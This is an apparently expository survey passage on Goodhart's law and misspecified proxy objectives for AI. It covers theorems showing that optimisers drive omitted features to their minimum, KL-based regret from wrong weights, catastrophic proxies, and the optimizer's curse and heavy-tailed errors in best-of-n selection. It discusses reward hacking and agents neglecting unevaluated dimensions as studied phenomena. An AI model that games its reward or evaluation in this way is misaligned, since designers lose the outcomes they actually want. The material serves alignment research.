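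The entry uses the example of an AI that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness to suggest what the missing condition might be. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but only a minute fraction of the possible number. Producing as many smiles as possible would mean making molecular smiley faces, with almost no happiness. The outcome that maximises U therefore scores fairly well on Û, but maximising Û achieves almost nothing of value by U.

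### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of the claim in a model. A state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each feature that people care about. True utility U and a cost function C are both continuous and strictly increasing in every feature. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each feature i must also be at or above its lower bound b_i. A state that meets both conditions is feasible.

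The proxy Û counts fewer than L features and is continuous and strictly increasing in those it counts. A robot starts from a feasible state and changes the world gradually, staying within the feasible states, so that Û approaches its highest feasible value. The model places no other restrictions on the robot's route.

The first theorem is that if the state of the world converges, every omitted feature ends at its lower bound. To prove it, suppose that the state converges to s*, where some omitted feature k is still above b_k. Lowering k slightly leaves Û unchanged, because Û does not depend on k, but brings the cost strictly below the limit. Since C is continuous, some feature that Û includes can then be raised without exceeding the limit. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher Û than s*, which contradicts the fact that the robot's route leads to the maximum of Û.

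Neth's example from the opening section illustrates the theorem. There U = x + y, Û = x, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below 0. Suppose the robot starts at (2, 2), where U is 4, and uses up spare resources before it sacrifices anything. It can raise x to 4 without changing y, which raises U to 6. After that, x can grow only if y shrinks. Cutting y from 2 to 1 raises x by only 0.17, and cutting it from 1 to 0 raises x by another 0.08. The robot makes both trades because any gain in x is a gain in Û, and it finishes at about (4.25, 0), where U ≈ 4.25.

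Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the sum of the squares of the four features cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

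Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, which both start at 3, while the other two features start at 5, so U = 16. No feature can go below zero. The system can use spare attention to raise revenue and engagement to 5 each, which brings U to its maximum of 20. It then keeps going until revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the other two features are 0, where U ≈ 14.1. In the paper's own simulation, true utility also rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting value, whichever two of the four features the proxy contained.

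### The compactness theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving the omitted features to their minimum may even be optimal, since those features might matter little. Their second theorem adds a condition under which it is bad.

The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for every number u the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it is closed and bounded. These sets are always closed, because U and C are continuous, so the condition amounts to saying that they are bounded. If we move far enough from any state, in whatever direction, the world becomes either unaffordable or worse than u. The lower bounds b_i play no part in this definition.

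Neth's example meets the condition. The cost limit keeps x and y below log₂ 20, or about 4.32. If x + y is also at least u, neither can be less than u − 4.32, so the set is bounded.

Optimisation is "u-costly" if true utility ends at or below u on every route that takes Û to its highest feasible value. (On a route where Û only keeps returning towards that value, true utility must keep dropping to u or lower.) The theorem is an equivalence. Compactness holds if and only if:

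for every level u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one feature, and every omitted feature k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

B is quantified last, so it can depend on the level u, the proxy and the feature, and the proof also holds the other features' lower bounds fixed. (Neth's restatement has "some unmentioned feature" where the original has every one.) The theorem therefore shows that, for any amount of damage, the proxy would do that much if some omitted feature could fall far enough. It doesn't show that a given proxy in a given world does unlimited damage.

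Compactness leads to costly optimisation because it limits how high Û can go among feasible states with true utility of at least u. If there are no such states, every outcome is worse than u. Otherwise, because the set of these states is compact, Û has a maximum on it. If the omitted feature k can be lowered from its value at that maximum, the robot can lower it and use the freed resources to increase a feature that Û counts. This gives a feasible state with a higher Û than any state in the set. As the robot approaches the highest feasible Û, it therefore passes the set's maximum, and every state with a Û above that maximum has true utility below u. When Compactness fails, the paper constructs a proxy and a route on which Û rises as far as it can while true utility keeps returning to u or higher.

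In Neth's example, the lower bound on y determines how bad the end state is. U ends at 4.25 with a bound of 0, at about −5.7 with a bound of −10, and at about −95.7 with a bound of −100, because x cannot exceed 4.32 no matter how much y the robot gives up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition for Compactness that is easier to interpret. They define a feature's sensitivity as its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, or how much U rises per unit of resources put into it. Compactness holds if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each feature, every marginal cost stays above some positive number, and each feature's sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as the feature grows. Each further unit of resources put into the same features then eventually adds almost nothing to U. The condition isn't necessary, since in Neth's example the marginal cost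 of a feature approaches zero as the feature falls, yet Compactness still holds.

### Too weak and too strong

Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that Compactness is the wrong condition to add to it, for two reasons.

Compactness is too weak a condition because it doesn't guarantee that anything gets worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* claims in its introduction that, from any initial state, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off. Its theorem proves this only if the features' lower bounds are low enough. In Neth's example Compactness holds, but a robot that starts at (2, 2) still makes things slightly better. It does harm only from a better start, such as (3, 3). Many real features also have a natural floor. The diversity of a video feed can't fall below that of one video on repeat, and how much harm that does is an empirical question.

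Compactness is also too strong an assumption because it excludes every U that is bounded below, even though a proxy can still fail when U has a lower bound. If every state is worth at least some number m, then setting u = m in the definition gives the set of all feasible states. This set is unbounded, and therefore not compact, because a feasible state stays feasible however far a feature is lowered.

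Neth shows this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks every state exactly as x + y does, so the robot still ends in the same corner, and the corner is still worse than (3, 3). But the new function violates Compactness. Excluding bounded utility functions is a serious drawback, since there are independent reasons to prefer them. Unbounded ones cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty.

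A proxy can also be harmless when Compactness fails. Let the cost limit be x + y ≤ 5, with U = x + 2y and Û = y. A unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x and adds twice as much utility, so the best policy is to put everything into y, which also maximizes the proxy. The omitted feature, x, falls to its minimum, whatever that is, with no loss of true utility.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

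Neth offers two replacements. Both refer to the feasible states as they are, with their actual lower bounds.

Minimal Balance requires at least one omitted feature to be above its lower bound in every feasible state where U is highest. By the first theorem, a robot that converges ends with all omitted features at their lower bounds. Under Minimal Balance, U is not at its highest in any such state, so regret is positive. In the example, U is highest where x and y are both about 3.32, so the condition holds.

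Neth defends it by comparing the features to parties bargaining over fixed resources. The proxy corresponds to the agreement that only some of the parties would reach, and it would be surprising if the best agreement for everyone gave nothing to those left out. But it can happen. Suppose the resource limit is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20 and U = x + 2y, with neither feature below 0. Increasing x then uses so many resources for the utility it adds that the best feasible state has x = 0. Optimizing a proxy that omits x therefore loses no utility, although Compactness holds.

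Positive regret is compatible with an improvement on the status quo, so Neth adds a stronger condition. Actual Balance requires some omitted feature k that is above its lower bound in the starting state s₀, with

U(s₀) > U(s) for every feasible state s in which k is at its lower bound.

Together with the first theorem, this implies that the end state is worse than the start, so the loss against the status quo is positive. In the example, the best feasible state with y = 0 has U ≈ 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for every start with y above 0 and U above 4.25. It holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), which matches the robot's behavior in each case.

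Minimal Balance and Actual Balance don't require utilities on a numerical scale. Minimal Balance depends only on which feasible states are best, so it still holds after any change to U that keeps the same states on top, even one that reorders all the others. Actual Balance depends only on whether states are better or worse than the start, so it still holds after any change that preserves the order of states. Compactness still holds when U is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it, but not after every change that preserves order, as the bounded version of x + y showed. Someone who doubts that value comes in amounts can therefore still accept Neth's argument. However, an ordering doesn't give the size of the loss, which is needed to decide whether a better proxy is worth obtaining.

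Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it states that minimising a certain omitted feature would make things worse than they are. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether real starting points are like (3, 3) or like (2, 2). Neth expects them to be like (3, 3), on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department that measures only its number of publications presumably produces papers of some significance now, and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance.

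The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* explains why starting points might be like this, using the old story of a Soviet nail factory that managers judged by the number of nails it made. The staff of a working factory have already made the changes that improve one feature without making another worse. This leaves the factory at or near a Pareto optimum, a state where no feature can improve unless another gets worse. From there, any rise in the number of nails must make something else worse. If the factory had instead begun with a random mould, the nails would have been as likely to be too big as too small, and pushing for more nails might well have improved their size.

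The post adds that this needn't cause a net loss immediately. A factory with a culture of needless perfectionism may gain from a push for quantity, up to a point. A comment on the post gives an earlier example similar to Neth's, with U = x + y, Û = x and the options on the circle x² + y² = 2. Maximising x moves the choice from (1, 1), where U is 2, to (√2, 0), where U is about 1.41. The reply to that comment changes the constraint to an inequality, which adds an interior where raising x always raises U. This helps explain why x looked like a good proxy at first.

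### How freely can an optimiser trade?

Neth's argument still relies on the first theorem, which requires an optimiser that can reduce one feature and use the freed resources to increase another. The model guarantees this by making cost strictly increasing in every feature. But real features often move together. A recommendation system controls revenue and well-being only through its choice of videos, and each video affects several features at once. If the videos that bring in revenue also tend to be the ones people are glad to have watched, the system may have no way to raise revenue by sacrificing well-being.

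A system needs some ability to raise a proxy without also raising true utility, and it probably needs more when the proxy already includes most of what people care about. So a system of limited ability may be able to maximise a good proxy safely, though the margin for error shrinks as its ability grows. On this view, the outcome depends on whether proxies or optimisers improve faster. Someone who holds this view can accept the theorem about the long run and still deny that a particular system will reach the point of doing harm before its designers have improved the proxy.

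The theorem describes the state to which optimisation converges, but not how long this takes. Neth concedes that nothing follows about how quickly true utility falls unless we assume more about the path optimisation takes. The view is also limited to fixed proxies, whereas both papers discuss updating the proxy and Neth also discusses stopping early.

### Wrong weights and forgotten values

The theorems so far concern proxies that omit a feature. A proxy that includes every feature but gives them the wrong weights can be far less harmful, and in one simple model we can calculate the loss exactly.

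Neth's example is already a case of it. Treat 2^x and 2^y as the amounts spent on the two features out of a budget of 20. Each feature is then the base-2 logarithm of what the robot spends on it, and every doubling of the spending adds one unit. If the proxy is Û = ax + y, the robot divides the budget in the ratio a to 1. With no lower bounds, the results are:

| Proxy | Share of budget spent on x | U reached | Regret |
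|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 50% | 6.64 | 0 |
| 2x + y | 66.7% | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 10x + y | 90.9% | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| 100x + y | 99.0% | 1.97 | 4.67 |
| 1000x + y | 99.9% | −1.32 | 7.97 |
| x alone | approaches 100% | falls without limit | grows without limit |

Doubling the weight on x adds very little regret. Each further tenfold increase adds about 3.3, and omitting y causes more regret than any wrong weight. If y can't fall below 0, regret stops growing at about 2.40, the same as for x alone in the original example.

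The general version has any number of goods and a fixed budget. Let f_j be the share of the budget spent on good j, and let

U = Σ c_j log f_j,

where c_j is the true importance of good j. To maximise U, the last bit of money must be worth the same everywhere, so c_j/f_j must be equal for all goods. The best share for each good is therefore its true weight, w_j = c_j/c, where c is the sum of all the c_j. An agent that works with assumed weights ŵ_j spends the share ŵ_j on good j instead. Subtracting the two utilities gives

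regret = c Σ w_j log(w_j/ŵ_j) = c · KL(w‖ŵ).

So the loss is proportional to the KL divergence between the true and assumed weights. Each set of weights is a division of a budget, not a distribution over outputs.

When the errors in the weights are small, the KL divergence is roughly half the sum of their squares, each divided by the true weight, so halving the errors cuts the loss to about a quarter. With two equally important goods, assuming weights of 60% and 40% does as much damage as losing 2% of the budget. Assuming 90% and 10% is equivalent to losing 40%, and assuming 99% and 1% to losing 80%. As an assumed weight approaches zero, the KL divergence grows without limit.

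This supports Yudkowsky's intuition about forgotten values, but not the stronger claim that every small mistake is fatal. The unlimited loss also depends on the logarithm, which makes having none of a good infinitely bad. If U were the average of the square roots of the two shares, forgetting one of two equally important goods would lower U only from 0.71 to 0.50. As with Neth's second objection, the size of the loss depends on how bad it is to have none of a good.

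### When the agent partly shares the aim

In practice, training may give an agent some of its designers' aims as well as a taste for high scores. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent of this kind. It divides a limited amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, each with diminishing returns, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If the designers give dimension i the weight w_i and the evaluation gives it r_i, the agent acts as if the weight were

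- λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for a dimension that the evaluation covers, and
- (1 − λ)w_i for one that it doesn't,

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. The main result is that the agent puts less effort into the uncovered dimensions than the designers would want.

Consider an example with two equally important dimensions, only one of them covered, with all weights equal to 1 and λ = 0.5. If quality is the square root of effort, the designers want an even split, but the agent puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension and 20% into the other. Total quality is about 5% below the best possible. Because the agent still puts some effort into the uncovered dimension, this result is milder than the first theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, where the robot optimizes only the proxy.

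The argument comes from economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang present their main result as an instance of this. They add that engineers can inspect a reward model, which employers can't do with most incentive schemes, and so could estimate before deployment which dimensions the agent will neglect.

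The paper describes the distortion as inevitable, but its proof of a strict loss requires that the agent and the designers each want some effort in every dimension. If the best plan puts all the effort into a covered dimension, the agent does the same and nothing is lost, as in the worlds where Minimal Balance fails. The paper also acknowledges that effort on a covered dimension may improve an uncovered one, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

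Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because the number of possible interactions between tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, faster than most evaluation budgets. This makes it plausible that the share of quality under evaluation will fall. It doesn't establish the paper's claim that the loss grows without limit, because the main result doesn't show how the loss depends on that share.

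### Proxies that are almost entirely right

A proxy can agree with U nearly everywhere and still rank the worst candidate first, as in the previous section's list of 1,000 candidates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies how accurate a proxy must be to rule this out. In their scenario, researchers train an agent until its value function passes some test of similarity to U, then deploy it to optimise the world.

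Their definition of an optimiser is deliberately broad. An optimiser takes an amount of optimising power, a target function to maximise and a starting distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. With zero power, the distribution doesn't change. As power increases, the average of the target function never falls. In the limit, all the probability moves to states where the target function is at its maximum, and the average approaches that maximum. One example is the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy in the opening section, with the optimising power in place of 1/β.

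A proxy is η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser, the average true utility ends at or below η as the optimiser's power grows without limit. It is catastrophic if this average ends at the lowest true utility of any state. The definition is demanding because a proxy that leads some optimisers to disaster and others to a good state doesn't count.

In the simplest version the world has a finite set X of states, and U and Û both lie between 0 and 1. The test limits the share of states on which they disagree to at most β (a rate here, not the strength of a penalty). Suppose U isn't constant and no state is perfect, so that U is always below 1. Then a catastrophic proxy can pass the test if and only if

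β ≥ 1/|X|,

where |X| is the number of states.

The proof has two cases. If β is below 1/|X|, the test doesn't allow even one disagreement, so the only proxy that passes is U itself. If β is at least 1/|X|, a proxy can pass while matching U everywhere except at the worst state, which it gives a score of 1. That state then has the highest score, so every optimiser ends there.

The paper's example is a railway junction where an agent sets two switches and two trains are approaching. If both trains turn, they crash.

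| Switches | U | Û |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy scores three of the four states correctly, but it scores the crash highest. To exclude such a proxy, the test must allow disagreement on less than a quarter of the states. Each added switch doubles the number of states, so with twenty switches the test would have to allow disagreement on fewer than one state in a million.

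If U takes at least three different values and m ≥ 1 states are perfect (U = 1), a catastrophic proxy must also lower the score of every perfect state, because any it left unchanged would tie with the worst state. This raises the threshold to (m + 1)/|X|, making the test easier to pass safely.

Cross and colleagues then let the states vary continuously and require U and Û to be continuous. The test now limits how often the two may differ by more than a set tolerance on states sampled from a probability density. However strict the tolerance and the limit, some catastrophic proxy passes. They build it by adding a spike to U at U's worst state, thin enough that sampling almost never lands on it.

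A third result concerns proxies that include every feature people care about, all with the right sign, but get the trade-offs between them wrong. If the possible combinations of features are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some Pareto-optimal combination has a true utility of η or less. In the paper's illustration, a restaurant agent's proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the agent may still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

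Neth's example behaves the same way. With the lower bounds at 0, a proxy of 20x + y rewards both features, yet its maximum is at (4.25, 0), the same corner reached by maximising x alone. The loss can be much smaller when x has less weight. In the table of weights, a proxy of 2x + y loses only 0.17. The theorem allows any trade-off, however far from the true one.

### Existence and prevalence

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. They call the spiked function in their proof "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. They suggest one that favours simple functions, but note that the probability of any given function then depends heavily on the computer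 model used to define simplicity.

*But exactly how complex and fragile*, a forum post, makes a similar reply to the original argument about fragile values. Its author guesses that the values a machine learns, though imperfect, will be much closer to human values than any that people try to write down. Forgetting to say that consciousness is good is like leaving the nostrils out of a description of a face, and modern systems that learn from examples don't usually make that kind of mistake. The author grants that imperfect alignment would be a big problem if an AI suddenly took over the world, but doubts that it would destroy all value.

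The comparison with faces leaves out the effect of optimisation. A network may judge ordinary photographs well and still give its highest score to an image that no person would call a face. A comment under the Arbital entry connects this to adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted to raise a network's output, and notes that they are easiest to find when the input has many dimensions. The commenter also speculates that an agent optimising a friend's utility function would be safer than one optimising a network's estimate of one's own, because two people recognise the same features of the world and differ mainly in how much weight they give them. The budget model is consistent with this, since a moderate error in the weights does little harm in that model but a missing feature does a lot.

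How often training produces a disastrous proxy also depends on the number of candidates. Suppose training results in a wrong score for just one of the four railway states, chosen at random, and that this score is a random number between 0 and 1. The crash scores highest only if it is the state with the wrong score and that score exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%.

Twenty switches give about a million configurations. If the best has a true utility of 0.9 and training misjudges one configuration in a thousand in the same random way, about 1,050 configurations have random scores. About 105 of those scores exceed 0.9, so the top score almost certainly belongs to a misjudged configuration. Because these errors are random, the selected configuration is on average no better than one picked blindly, even though training judges 99.9% of configurations correctly. That isn't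 catastrophic by Cross and colleagues' definition. If no error could raise a score by more than 0.05, the same number of mistakes would leave the selected configuration's true utility at most 0.05 below the best.

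## The view that the size of extreme errors decides

In the railway example with twenty switches, the outcome depended on how large the proxy's mistakes could be. Some researchers think that, in general, the harm a proxy does depends on how large its rarest, most extreme errors are.

They treat the proxy as true utility plus noise:

Û = U + e,

where e is random and independent of U. Independence means that a candidate's true utility carries no information about its error, so poor candidates are no more likely than good ones to get a flattering score. This is a strong assumption, and it carries everything that follows. It fails in Neth's example, where U = x + y and Û = x, because the error there is −y, and y is part of U. But it makes the problem simple enough to solve, and the solutions are less gloomy than the theorems about omitted features.

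### The optimizer's curse

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three options that are all worth 0. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85, so an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by about 0.85 on average.

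The same thing happens with any set of options, as long as each estimate is right on average. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the truly best one. Û(a) is never below Û(b), so its average is at least the average of Û(b), which is U(b). Since U(a) is never above U(b), a's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true utility. Picking the maximum is enough to cause this, even if the analyst is not an optimist.

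More options make the overestimate larger. If all the options are worthless, the winning estimate averages 1.54 with ten of them, 2.04 with thirty and 2.51 with a hundred. Real differences between the options make it smaller. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart, and Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected the results, because an error in the simulation had made the disappointment look too small. Some of the corrected figures are:

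| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original figure for a gap of 1 was 0.22, less than half the correct one. So even when the gap is as large as a typical error, the winner falls short of its estimate by about half a standard deviation.

### Disappointment without a bad choice

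A choice can be disappointing without being wrong. With three worthless options, disappointment is 0.85 but regret is 0, because no option was better. The curse concerns how much the winner is worth. Whether another candidate would have been a better bet depends on how reliable the scores are relative to each other.

To separate the two, we can ask what a score implies about U. Suppose that, before seeing any scores, we expect each candidate's true utility to follow a standard normal distribution, and that the candidate's error is normal with mean 0 and variance v. The score then has variance 1 + v, of which U contributes 1, and the expected utility of a candidate with score s is

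s / (1 + v).

The division pulls every score towards the average, and pulls noisier scores more strongly. If v is the same for all candidates, every score shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same. The highest-scoring candidate still has the highest expected utility, although its score overstates that utility.

If the error variance v differs between candidates, the one with the highest score may not have the highest expected utility. Suppose candidate A scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and candidate B scores 1.6 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected utilities are 3/4 = 0.75 and 1.6/1.25 = 1.28, so B's is higher even though its score is little more than half of A's. B's true utility is higher than A's about 71% of the time. A would need a score above 5.12 to have the higher expected utility.

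Smith and Winkler recommend making this adjustment before choosing, and describe it as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, then picks the option with the highest expected value. The result is only as accurate as the prior and the error variances. An analyst who believed that A's error variance was also 0.25 would give A an expected utility of 2.4 and pick the wrong candidate without realizing it.

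Statisticians have also worked on the narrower problem of estimating a winner's value. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid after selection, for example for the best policy found in a randomised trial. These methods correct the overestimate of the winner's value but don't change which candidate is selected.

Best-of-n compares raw scores without making either adjustment. If a reward model is noisier on unusual answers than on ordinary ones, unusual answers will win more often than they should. Some of the harm from proxy selection may therefore come from ignoring differences in reliability, and a designer who could measure those differences could remove that harm.

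### Normal errors

From here on, every candidate's error comes from the same distribution. Let U be standard normal and let e be normal with variance v. Expected U at score s is then s/(1 + v), which rises in proportion to s, however high s is.

The average score of the winner in best-of-n is m(n)·√(1 + v), where m(n) is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws. Dividing by 1 + v gives the winner's average true utility:

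m(n) / √(1 + v).

A perfect score would achieve m(n), so the proxy achieves a constant fraction of it. The fraction, 1/√(1 + v), is the correlation between Û and U. These are the gains over a random draw, in standard deviations of U:

| n | Perfect score | Errors as variable as U (v = 1) | Errors with three times the standard deviation (v = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
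| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.22 |

With v = 1 and n = 100, the winner's score averages about 3.55 and its true utility 1.77, so on average half of the score is error. That utility is still about what selecting by a perfect score would achieve with 16 candidates. Every column keeps rising as n grows, even the one for a proxy that is mostly noise.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 forum post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, begins with this case in reply to the idea that optimising any imperfect proxy hard enough must fail. Under joint normality, they write, "The proxy is inefficient, but it's not doomed." Arbital credits this counterexample to Garrabrant, and it is valid under its assumptions. The rest of the post examines how much the result depends on the normal distribution.

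Even when errors are normal, the correlation between Û and U deteriorates among the highest-scoring candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this correlation within the top fraction α of candidates by score as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation falls to zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm.

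For normal errors they prove that the correlation tends to zero, but extremely slowly. With v = 1, it is 0.71 over all candidates, about 0.30 in the top 1% and nearly 0.2 in the top millionth. It falls because most candidates above a high cut-off are only just above it, and such small differences in score are weak evidence of differences in U. Average utility in the top group still rises as the cut-off rises, so a low correlation among the finalists is not by itself evidence that selection has gone too far.

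### One enormous error or two moderate surprises

A very high score means that U is very high, e is very high, or both are fairly high. Which of these is most likely depends on how quickly extreme values of U and e become rare, and the normal distribution is an unusually favourable case.

Suppose first that U and e have the same distribution, and that a candidate scores 10. If their density is normal, proportional to exp(−x²/2), an even split of 5 and 5 has a likelihood proportional to exp(−25), while a split of 10 and 0 has one proportional to exp(−50). Each further unit of U or e reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last, so a score of 10 most likely comes partly from U and partly from e. A candidate with a very high score then usually has a high U.

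If the density is instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), it falls off much more slowly. The even split of 5 and 5 then has a likelihood proportional to exp(−4.47), and the lopsided split of 10 and 0 has one proportional to exp(−3.16), which makes the lopsided split 3.7 times as likely. For a score of 100, it is about 63 times as likely. Each further unit added to a large value now lowers the likelihood by a smaller factor than the last, so an extreme score almost always comes from one extreme component. The boundary between the two cases is an exponential density, proportional to exp(−|x|), under which all splits are equally likely.

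When true utility U and the error have the same distribution, the extreme component is U half the time. If U has the thinner tail, though, a very high U is less likely than a very large error, so the extreme component is nearly always the error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition of a heavy tail. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

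e^(tx) · P(e > x) → ∞ as x → ∞,

which means that large errors eventually become more common than any exponential decay would allow. They add that, strictly speaking, no score over a finite set of texts can be heavy-tailed, because it has a maximum. A real score counts as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

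The effect on selection appears even when U takes only two values. Suppose half of all candidates are bad (U = 0) and half are good (U = 1). A good candidate scores s if its error is s − 1, and a bad one if its error is s. The odds that a candidate with score s is good therefore equal the density of e at s − 1 divided by its density at s. The table gives the resulting probabilities for three error distributions: the standard normal; the Laplace distribution with scale 1, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero; and Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x³.

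| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 69% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, a score of 10 is almost conclusive evidence that the candidate is good, because an error of 10 is vastly rarer than an error of 9. With Student's t errors, errors of 9 and 10 are almost equally common, so a score of 10 is weaker evidence than a score of 2. So under Student's t errors, the chance that the best-of-n winner is good rises from 50% for a random draw to about 72% at n = 8, stays near that at n = 16, and then falls to about 58% at n = 1,000 and 51% at n = 1,000,000.

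### When selection returns to the average

Thomas and Kwa stated the general result in their post, and Kwa and colleagues later published it with a full proof. They model selection as a cut-off, keeping only candidates with a score of at least t, and ask what average U approaches as t grows. If

- U and e are independent and U has a finite mean,
- e is subexponential, and
- U has a sufficiently lighter tail than e, so that t^p · P(U > t) / P(e > t) → 0 for some p > 1,

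then the average U of the candidates above the cut-off tends to the average U of all candidates. The selection achieves nothing.

Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. An error distribution is subexponential if, for two independent errors e₁ and e₂, the ratio P(e₁ + e₂ > x) / P(e₁ > x) tends to 2 as x grows. An extreme sum then almost always comes from one extreme error, and the limit is 2 because either error can be the extreme one. Power laws, log-normal distributions, and distributions with tails like exp(−x^a) for a between 0 and 1 are all subexponential.

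The proof turns the comparison of explanations into a calculation. Kwa and colleagues choose a quantity h that grows with t, but slowly, and divide the possible values of U into four ranges:

- Below −h, values of U were rare to begin with, and a high score makes them rarer, because they would need an even larger error.
- Between −h and h lie nearly all candidates. A heavy tail is so flat around t that an error above t + h is almost as likely as one above t − h. A score above t therefore leaves the distribution of U within this range almost unchanged.
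- Between h and t − h, both U and e must be large at the same time, which is much less likely than one enormous error.
- Above t − h, U supplies nearly the whole score by itself. U's lighter tail makes this rare in comparison with an enormous error.

Only the range around zero matters in the limit, and U has the same average there as before. The third condition includes the power p because candidates in the top range have a U of around t. If their share shrank only in proportion to 1/t, they would still raise the average noticeably, so their share has to shrink faster.

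Kwa and colleagues also prove that average U above the cut-off can instead grow without limit, however thin U's own tail is. This happens when U is independent of e and has a finite mean but no upper limit, and P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) tends to zero, as it does for normal errors.

Laplace errors fall between the two theorems because their ratio P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) settles at a constant. If U is standard normal and the Laplace errors have the same variance, expected U levels off at about 1.41 as the score rises. With normal errors of that variance, best-of-100 selection already reaches an expected U of 1.77, so proxies with the same overall correlation with U can have very different limits.

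### How catastrophic is the average?

Thomas and Kwa call the return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart" because all the optimisation is wasted. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that "catastrophic" should be kept for outcomes much worse than average, such as an AI that takes apart everything people value for raw materials. The objection is fair because, in the terms of the opening section, the theorem describes a large regret but no loss against a random draw.

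The exercises in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* include a proof that selecting by a proxy whose error is independent of true utility never does worse, on average, than picking at random. A candidate with true utility u clears the cut-off t if its error is at least t − u, and the chance of that never falls as u rises. Selection therefore favours candidates with higher U, if only slightly, and can't lower the average. The same holds for best-of-n, because a higher U never reduces a candidate's chance of winning. In Wahi's five-output example, best-of-256 did worse than a random draw, which was possible only because the largest errors belonged to poor outputs.

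The heavy-tail theorem implies that searching hard does no better on average than picking a candidate at random, which doesn't directly support the fears about fragile values. How bad that is depends on the base distribution. A random answer from a well-trained chatbot is often usable, but a random plan for a difficult project is probably worthless.

Thomas and Kwa have in mind a case of the second sort, a proposal to make advanced AI safe by having AI systems write alignment research, meaning plans for keeping such systems under control, and picking the plans that human judges rate highest. Here U is the quality of a plan and e is the judges' error. If very good plans are as rare as extreme values in a normal distribution, while judges occasionally make enormous mistakes, then the top-rated plan out of a huge number is no better than a random one. They conclude that the evaluator's errors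 should be light-tailed, since nobody knows how heavy the tail of plan quality is. They concede that the model's assumptions, including independence, fail in reality.

A commenter on the post suggests averaging many independent ratings because averages tend towards a normal distribution. This is true of the middle of the distribution but not of its far tail, since one enormous error among ten ratings still pulls the average up. If the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x³, averaging ten ratings makes extreme errors about a hundred times rarer, but their probability still falls as 1/x³, so averaging delays the return to the random-draw average but doesn't prevent it.

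### When harder selection does harm

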